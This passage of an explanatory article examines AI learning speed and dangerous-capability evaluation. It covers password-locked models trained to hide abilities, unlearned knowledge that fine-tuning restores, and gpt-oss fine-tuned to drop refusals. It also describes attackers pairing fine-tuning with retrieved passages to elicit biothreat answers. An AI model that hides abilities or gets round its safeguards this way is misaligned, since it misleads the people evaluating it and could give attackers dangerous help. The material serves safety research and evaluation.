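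Context length limits how much a model can learn in context, and the capacity of the weights being trained limits how much it can learn from fine-tuning. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if those weights can store too little of the lesson, fine-tuning can't catch up with learning in context, however much data the model sees. If all the material fits in the context and fine-tuning still does better, the model must have failed to use some of the material in its context. The gap is a minimum estimate of how much it missed.

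### Hidden abilities

Many fine-tuning curves rise sharply at the start. Much of this rise may be elicitation of abilities the model already had, since a few examples can correct the format of its answers or stop it from refusing. Donoway and colleagues point out that, before training, a model with a hidden ability can get the same score as a model that lacks the ability.

Researchers can't tell from the training method whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had or created a new one. They often assume that demonstrations elicit abilities and that reinforcement learning (in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the successful ones) creates new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that they have to check this in each case.

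In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the problem by hiding abilities on purpose. For programming, they trained a capable model with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model when it didn't. A tester who didn't know the password would have thought the model could barely program. The researchers then fine-tuned it on good answers, without using the password, and measured how much of its ability returned.

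On tasks with long answers, one demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a whole program. Abilities also returned in subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover, even when each subject had its own password. A model can hardly learn biology from demonstrations in another subject, so it must have known the biology already.

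However many demonstrations a weaker model provided, performance stayed below the locked model's hidden ability. This could be a serious problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers. It often worked, but it did badly in mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce.

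Abilities hidden by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover, so the researchers also trained small models from scratch to hide an ability. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later tested a new method of hiding abilities. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to recover them, and examples in the prompt worked reasonably well. A model that came to hide an ability on its own could still behave quite differently from one that researchers trained to hide it.

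Other work measures how little training is needed to elicit abilities a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that changing only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could produce up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* used excess description length, which measures the useful information taken from the training data, and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

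### Unlearned or never learned?

Developers sometimes use unlearning methods to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject and is meant to preserve it on other subjects. The model then does badly on tests of the unwanted subject, but fine-tuning can reveal whether the knowledge is gone.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared a model that had unlearned medicine with models that had never learned much about it. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For one model they removed whole medical documents from the pretraining text, and for another they removed only the medical tokens within documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as a model trained on the unfiltered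 text, using the learning rate that reached that point soonest.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed the fewest tokens to recover. The model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many, and the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The unlearned model had started with a much higher loss than the other two, so on a static test it would have appeared to know the least.

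O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a similar test on knowledge related to biological threats. They filtered text on this subject out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not reduce general performance, and the models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

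Those added safeguards also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models' scores on the biology questions rose even though the articles did not teach the relevant biology, so they must have kept that knowledge despite the safeguards. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning slower still by combining filtering with what they call suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model then needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles:

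| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made relearning about 20 times slower than filtering documents alone did. It also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. They changed the strength of suppression and the amount of token filtering for the largest models, so the comparison across sizes isn't perfectly controlled.

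In the table, a model trained without medical documents caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical articles, and their unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from educational web pages. A filtered model could make up much of the difference by learning how medical articles are usually written. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, where style helps much less. Their models were also larger and had much more pretraining. Questions about facts are the better test of how fast a model acquires knowledge.

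### Telling the two apart

The experiments suggest several ways to separate elicitation from learning:

| Evidence | Hidden ability | New ability | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training needed | Often one to a few hundred examples | Usually far more | One example can teach a simple rule |
| Performance on untaught items | Rises along with the taught ones | Rises only where the lesson applies | A general lesson, such as a method or an answer format, also carries over |
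| Comparison with a model that never saw the material | The tested model improves much faster | The two improve at similar speeds | The comparison model may have seen related material |

The amount of training is the easiest evidence to measure, but it is weak on its own. Suppose a model can decode messages in 1,024 different ciphers and has to guess which one a test uses. Identifying the cipher takes 10 bits of information, so a single worked example could raise the score from almost zero to 100%. The model would have learned which cipher the test uses, but it already knew how to decode it.

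Testing a model on items it wasn't taught works best when the items are unrelated facts. If researchers teach a model 50 such facts and it also improves on 50 others, it can't have worked out the others from the lesson. They still need to rule out better guessing and formatting as causes of the improvement, for example by including questions about invented facts, which the model could not know. A lack of transfer is less informative. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on subjects in which it had never hidden its ability did little to improve its performance on the subjects in which it had.

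The clearest answer comes from fine-tuning a comparison model that was first trained without the material, using the same fine-tuning data and settings. This shows how long a model takes to learn the material rather than recall it. But training a large comparison model is very expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it. Filtering is also imperfect, so even this model may have already seen some of the material.

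A model that relearns slowly isn't necessarily safe, because an attacker can use another route. O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data did well on questions about biological threats when the context included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on such topics prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a relevant passage together. Measurements of learning speed therefore need to include the combination of routes an attacker would use.

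O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run 10,000. They think good training material could be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The number of different documents may be a better measure of that obstacle than the number of steps.

### Worst-case tests before release

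Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so testing only the released version can understate the risk. In August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues took OpenAI's open model gpt-oss before its release and fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and to perform well in each field, mainly through reinforcement learning, and did not release the fine-tuned versions.

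The model's scores in biology rose considerably. On one set of questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so the attack mostly brought out abilities the model already had or gave it a tool. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training for that task. It beat the older o3 model by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others.

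Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon. In simulated networks, where it had to link several steps of an attack, it never succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High", OpenAI's capability threshold, in either field.

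This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, but it can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and restoring material removed before pretraining might have helped. OpenAI had filtered out harmful material and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. The halving had no clear effect on the model's biology scores, which is plausible given how slowly recall falls as exposure decreases. On Christoph and colleagues' curve, cutting the mentions of a fact from 200 to 100 lowers the fastest learner's chance of recalling it only from 53% to 49%.

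The researchers also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous. They mostly report final scores, so it is hard to tell how well the model would have scored with less training or whether more training would have raised its scores. Plotting every test score against the amount of training, separately for removing refusals and for teaching each field, would help answer both questions.

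## Is an AI system's learning speed distinct from its general ability?

For children, a learning score typically adds a few percentage points to what ordinary tests already predict. It might add less for AI systems. If the examples in a model's context only cue a task it learned in training, its learning score is largely another measure of what it already knows.

### Recognising a task or learning one

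Suppose a model's context contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review without a label. The model might recognise the job as judging whether a reviewer liked the film, which it learned to do in training. Researchers call this task recognition. Or it might work out from the examples which reviews get which label, which they call task learning. With ordinary labels, both lead to the same answer, so researchers change the labels to tell them apart:

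| Labels in the examples | How a good review might be labelled | What could produce the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Positive" | Recognition or learning |
| Random | "Positive" or "negative", by coin toss | Recognition |
| Flipped | "Negative" | Learning that overrides recognition |
| Arbitrary symbols | "7", with "3" for bad reviews | Learning |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on 26 datasets using examples with random labels, usually 16 at a time. Scores were at most about five points lower than with correct labels. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and what the possible answers were.

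Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score close to zero. When all the example labels were flipped, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The flipped labels had little effect on small models' answers.

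*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples hardly raised the score. With arbitrary symbols, which the researchers reassigned for every question, extra examples helped large models a lot but small models only a little. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with symbols as they did with correct labels.

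So large models can learn a new rule from examples, and Min and colleagues' result applies mostly to smaller models and familiar tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) adds evidence that this learning is more than memory. It reports that models with more than 400 million parameters were nearly perfect at continuing one kind of pattern made of randomly chosen tokens, which they can't have seen in training.

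The evidence on whether small models can follow flipped labels is weaker than it looks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they never do, based on a measure that came out at exactly zero. But the measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it is always zero when there are only two labels. The models' answers matched the flipped labels about half the time, which is a more useful figure and roughly what guessing would produce.

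Recognition and learning may also differ only in degree. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models trained on text from a mixture of many hidden tasks, and concluded that in-context learning in such models mostly consists of identifying the right task. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might learn arbitrary symbols by linking them to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

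Task learning improved with model size in these experiments, as most abilities do, so it is hard to separate from general ability. Training after pretraining has a more selective effect. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Google's PaLM models on tasks phrased as instructions made them better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the lost ability. A learning score may therefore depend on how readily a model sets aside what it knows, which developers can change without much changing its overall ability.

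### More examples, smaller differences

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral, on nine tasks that use as little ordinary language as possible. One task is to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros, and another is to check a route through a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in its context.

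Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most studies provide, and the models' scores moved closer together as the number of examples grew. Mixtral improved most and GPT-4o least. Replacing the written instructions with random words lowered accuracy little once there were enough examples, which suggests that the models were learning from the examples themselves. But de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the improvement came from learning the answer format.

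The models' learning was also fragile. Accuracy fell when test items came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the prompt had the model reason step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust form of it.

The best average accuracy was 94% on spotting a pattern in a string and 63% on checking maze routes, although a simple kind of machine can do either task. This gap may only mean that mazes are harder. To show that models have a general ability to learn, researchers would need to find that models that learn one task quickly also learn others quickly, and four models are too few to show this.

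### Comparing models with an exact learner

Most tests can show only that one model learns faster than another. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares models with a learner that makes the best possible use of each example, given certain assumptions.

They invented a simple computer with five instructions and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each program has a weight, and shorter programs weigh more. A hidden program turns one string of bits into another, and the learner has to predict its next output from examples. The exact learner discards every program that contradicts the examples, then calculates:

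probability of an output = weight of the remaining programs that give it / weight of all the remaining programs

Suppose three programs remain, with weights of 4, 2 and 2. If the first two output 101 and the third outputs 110, the learner gives 101 a probability of 6/8, or 75%. No other method predicts better on average if hidden programs occur in proportion to these weights.

The exact learner was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. The language models averaged 62% after eight. The typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the exact learner on the tasks it solved. In 41% of their wrong answers, the models copied an output from one of the examples.

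Ozelim and Zenil's main score measures how closely a model's probabilities match the exact learner's. A perfect match scores 1, and choosing at random among 0, 1 and "end" at every step scores 0.5. Of 81 runs with usable probabilities, 78 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 answered 86% of questions correctly but scored only 0.33. Across models, the score's correlation with accuracy was −0.19, not significantly different from zero. The score also showed no clear relationship with model size, although accuracy rose with size.

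The score is a doubtful measure of learning, so this is weak evidence that learning is separate from ability. The researchers didn't tell the models about the computer or the weights, so a model could learn well from different assumptions and still score badly. When models had to predict an output one bit at a time, 89% of the mismatch came from predicting when the output would end. The exact learner was often wrong about this too, because the researchers had selected outputs of at least three bits and it still predicted that many would end sooner. As a result, 39 of 80 runs predicted the actual outputs better than the exact learner did. If we ignore the endings, most runs still score below the random baseline, but the ranking of the models is almost completely different.

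Another of the study's measures counts reversals, where a model gets a question right and then gets it wrong after seeing another example. This measure doesn't depend on the exact learner's assumptions. Reversals were common, at about one for every two questions newly solved, and their number was unrelated to accuracy. However, they could still depend on ability. Models that solve either no questions or all of them have no reversals, so the number could rise and then fall as ability increases, leaving no overall correlation.

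Comparing versions of the same model avoids this problem. Ministral-3-14B had 9 reversals before instruction tuning and 39 after, and a Qwen model went from 35 to 60. Instruction tuning did not reduce either model's accuracy. This is better evidence that an aspect of learning can change while ability stays the same, though it comes from only two model families.

### One factor behind most benchmarks

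AI benchmarks seem to have a general factor, as mental tests do. Researchers estimate it as a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that this factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% in a set of leading models.

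Part of the correlation between models' scores on different tests comes from comparing older models with newer ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and even height would be closely correlated because all three increase with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes the same point about models, since early ones are bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at it. Models also share much of their training data.

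Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The second group contains only four models, so the drop may not be real. Still, a learning score might add new information about models released in the same month, even if it looks redundant across several generations.

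The remaining variation could be noise or something more specific. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within a category, so a benchmark's subject makes only a modest difference. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second factor, of borderline significance, that is higher for models that are good at agent tasks and bad at vision. Agents can learn from feedback as they work, so this factor may partly reflect learning, but it could equally reflect what developers chose to train their models on.

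None of this settles whether learning is distinct, because nearly all the benchmarks are static. Researchers could add learning tests and fit a bifactor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes for ordinary benchmarks:

score = a × general ability + b × ability specific to the benchmark + error

Here a and b show how strongly the score depends on each ability. A large b for the learning tests would mean that they measure something beyond general ability. This extra ability might only be skill with long inputs, so researchers would also need to know what it predicts.

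### Nine models and an unstable correlation

*EvaLearn* makes the most direct claim that learning is distinct from general ability. It reports that learning measures are "not strongly correlated" with static ability, citing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored high at first but got worse with feedback.

In the published scores, a model's score on separate problems has a correlation of −0.40 with its gain from feedback. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.36, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Leaving out one model, o3-mini, changes the correlation to −0.85. The models also come from only five developers, so they aren't fully independent.

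The answer also depends on which learning score we use. A model's score with feedback looks much less distinct from general ability than its gain does, because it includes everything the model could already do. Unlike the gain, it has a correlation of 0.88 with the model's score on separate problems.

Some of *EvaLearn*'s evidence comes from single tasks, where chance has more influence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking both solved 31.7% of the sequential reasoning problems when given them separately. With feedback, GPT-4o gained 0.5 points and Claude gained 14.5. But there are only 60 problems, so each score has a standard error of around 6 points, and the difference between the gains could well be due to chance. There are also ceiling effects, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.6% of the classification problems without feedback, leaving little room for improvement.

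The gains aren't all noise, however. On classification and the three kinds of reasoning, models that gained more on one task tended to gain more on the others, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.94. Models may differ in a general ability to use feedback, but the correlations could also arise because some models had trouble with long inputs, or because those that started with high scores had less room to improve.

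Other tests give mixed results. In *EdgeBench*, the five models stayed in the same order from the second hour to the twelfth, and the top two also improved the most in that time. In Epoch AI's board game, however, the leading models' scores rose for a year with no sign of better learning.

### What would show that learning is distinct?

To be useful, a learning score needs incremental validity, meaning that it improves on predictions of later performance made from static scores alone. Even a reliable correlation of zero between learning and static scores wouldn't show this, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with static scores.

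To test this, researchers could give many models a set of static tests and a learning test, then measure how well each model does on other tasks after further experience. Embretson's study of Air Force recruits had a similar design. The researchers would first predict the later results from the static scores, then add the learning score and see whether predictions improved for models they hadn't used to fit the formula. They should also check whether adding another static test as long as the learning test would help as much.

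The later results must come from a separate test. In *EvaLearn*, a model's gain is its score with feedback minus its first score, so adding the gain to the first score predicts the score with feedback perfectly by definition.

As with children's tests, a learning score adds less the more it overlaps with static scores. A high overlap is plausible because ordinary benchmarks share a large general factor. If static scores correlate at 0.85 with later performance and learning scores correlate at 0.80 with it, the learning score explains an additional 13% of the variance in later performance when the two kinds of score correlate at 0.60, but only 0.6% when they correlate at 0.90.

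Such a study would need far more than nine models. If static scores account for 75% of the variance in later performance and the learning score adds another 5%, the study would need about 35 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With nine, the learning score would have to account for more than half of the remaining variance to give the same chance. Related models provide less information than independent ones, so a study that included them would need more than 35.

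None of the AI studies discussed so far has tested learning scores in this way. *One Capability or Many?* comes closest. It compares two ways of checking economic benchmarks, by whether their scores form a separate factor and by what the scores predict. It finds that the two can disagree, so factor analysis alone can't show whether a learning score is worth having.

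## Could learning speed give early warning of dangerous capabilities?

A learning score might be useful for safety even if it adds little to predictions of models' general performance. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These tests measure what the model can do at the time, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. After release, users give it documents, better tools and hours of feedback. If the developer has published the weights, users can also fine-tune it.

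Two models may both fail a test for dangerous capabilities even though one is much closer to a capability threshold. Measuring learning speed could tell them apart before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or keep the weights private.

### Two models that both fail

Suppose two invented models, X and Y, work on a set of tasks with feedback. Their average scores follow a simple version of the curve that the *EdgeBench* researchers fitted to AI agents:

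score after t hours = 80 / (1 + tmid / t)

Models X and Y both have a ceiling score of 80. The time a model takes to reach half its ceiling, tmid, is 2 hours for X and 40 hours for Y. The capability threshold is a score of 60.

| Time with feedback | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.8 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 68.6 | 78.7 |
| Model Y | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 18.5 | 60.0 |

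After six minutes, both models score near zero. If the score is the chance of solving each task, X has a 46% chance of solving none of 20 tasks and Y has a 96% chance, so the two could easily get the same result. After an hour of feedback, their scores are clearly different. X reaches the threshold after 6 hours and Y after 120.

On this curve, a model reaches 60 after three times its tmid, and testers can calculate tmid from a single score. If the one-hour score is off by a point in either direction, they will predict that X needs between 5.7 and 6.3 hours and that Y needs between 77 and 237, so the forecast is vague for Y, the slower model. But testers who can run a six-hour test don't need a forecast for X, because they will see it reach 60. Forecasts would be most useful for slow learners and for lessons that are expensive to give, such as long fine-tuning runs.

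A model that learns slowly isn't necessarily safe either, since 120 hours is only five days. The developer has to decide how much teaching a determined user could manage, then assess whether that much would take the model past the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that testers know the ceiling and shape of the curve. In *EdgeBench*, the curve was smooth only when averaged over many tasks, and a test of one dangerous ability may include far fewer tasks.

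### What safety frameworks ask for

Developers have known for years that models improve after testing. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much models gained from better prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have been needed to get the same result. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These were rough estimates based on published benchmark scores, and the models are long out of date, but the results suggested that a fixed safety margin could disappear quickly.

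The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, published the same year, included such a margin. Its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in training scale between a model and the next threshold. A single technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in training scale would use up most of that buffer. If their effects multiplied, two such techniques would be equivalent to a 25-fold increase, far more than the buffer allowed for.

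Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It switched to informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models. It also decided to repeat its full assessment after six months of post-training improvements instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A learning curve would be one way to measure that distance.

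The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analyses for models significantly more capable or riskier than those already covered. This schedule gives the company regular chances to notice that a released model has become more dangerous, but a model like X could cross a threshold on its first day.

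One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the speed of AI development, rather than how fast any one model learns. The company will consider AI research dangerously automated if progress reaches double its previous rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define, and has revised it twice since February 2026.

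It has also been hard to apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agree with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they think it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even with extensive data, experts can disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared.

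OpenAI relies more on making the first test as demanding as possible. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, testers use the highest settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, as its worst-case tests of gpt-oss later did. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also reassesses a model when a major change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the earlier assessment outdated.

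Under the framework, if a model is below the "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that they are significantly more capable. This exception is sensible for a model like Y after a short lesson, but not for one like X. A learning test could help here, because a steep learning curve would be a good reason to test the fine-tuned versions too.

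Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In early 2025, the company described an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The reasoning is close to that behind measuring learning speed, because the right threshold depends on how fast the model could improve between tests.

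The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin to allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for capabilities the tests miss. Developers who sign it generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, but it has no power to stop a release.

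All these bodies try to allow for later improvement through margins, stronger elicitation or repeat testing, but none of them limits how fast a particular model may learn. Margins would be easier to justify if developers measured learning speed, since a model that learns quickly needs a wider margin than a slower one with the same score.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a different yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. They usually report its logarithm, which is the same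 as the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every p were 1/2, the log-perplexity would be 0.69. The calculation resembles the code length used to measure learning, but the model's weights stay fixed, so perplexity is a static score apart from anything the model picks up from earlier in the same text.

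Under the proposal, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on this loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want developers to agree on limits and have safeguards ready before each further step.

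Perplexity has some advantages as a measure of progress. Many benchmarks have become too easy for current models, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has remained informative. Perplexity can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on one fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

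But nobody can tell from perplexity alone which dangerous abilities a model has. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Using a perplexity limit to stop development just short of a particular danger would require such predictions.

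Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data but raised three problems, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. The most important problem is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

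These models are a real example of the problem that X and Y illustrate. A static score taken after pretraining did not show how much further training could add. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had little advantage over it in perplexity. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from what it did after pretraining.

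Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

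Limits on learning speed would have similar weaknesses. A developer could make a model look like a slow learner by choosing poor fine-tuning settings or unhelpful feedback. Kaplan prefers to add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would show gains the developer has already made, but not how much a finished model could still learn from its users.

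Ivanov's November 2026 analysis gives a newer estimate of progress outside pretraining. It covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fits this formula:

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The capability scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The value of c is 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have the same perplexity and one was released a year later, the later model would typically score about seven points higher. The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of that progress would therefore have continued at a fixed perplexity, so a limit on perplexity could at most have halved the pace. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

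The estimate may be too low for periods when someone invents a new training method. All 19 models could already reason step by step, so the sample leaves out the move from ordinary to reasoning models. On Anthropic's figures, which seem to use a similar scale, that move raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 in about a year. Unlike Davidson and colleagues, Ivanov compares different models released at different times, so the seven points a year measure developers' progress and don't show how much any one model improved after its release.

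### Is a static score enough?

One objection to measuring learning speed is that ordinary scores may already provide the warning. They do in the invented example, because X and Y have the same ceiling and the same type of curve, so testers could calculate when each will reach 60 from their six-minute scores of 3.8 and 0.2. The testers' only problem was having too few tasks. With 2,000 tasks, X would solve about 76 and Y about 4, and the testers wouldn't need to teach either model anything.

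A larger static test would often take fewer resources, but many tests of dangerous abilities need experts to write and mark them, so 2,000 tasks may be out of reach. Models may also have different ceilings. Suppose a third model, Z, has a ceiling of 50 and a tmid of 1.2 hours. It scores 3.8 after six minutes, as X does, but can never reach 60. A larger static test would not distinguish X from Z. Even after an hour, X scores 26.7 and Z scores 22.7, so the learning test would have to run for several hours before Z's curve clearly began to flatten.

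Rathi and Radford's unlearned model would have scored lowest on a static test of medical knowledge, but it regained that knowledge fastest. This is the best experimental evidence that learning speed can reveal a risk that static scores miss. However, the model's developers had deliberately suppressed what it knew, and static scores may be more reliable for ordinary models.

### Harmless lessons and dangerous ones

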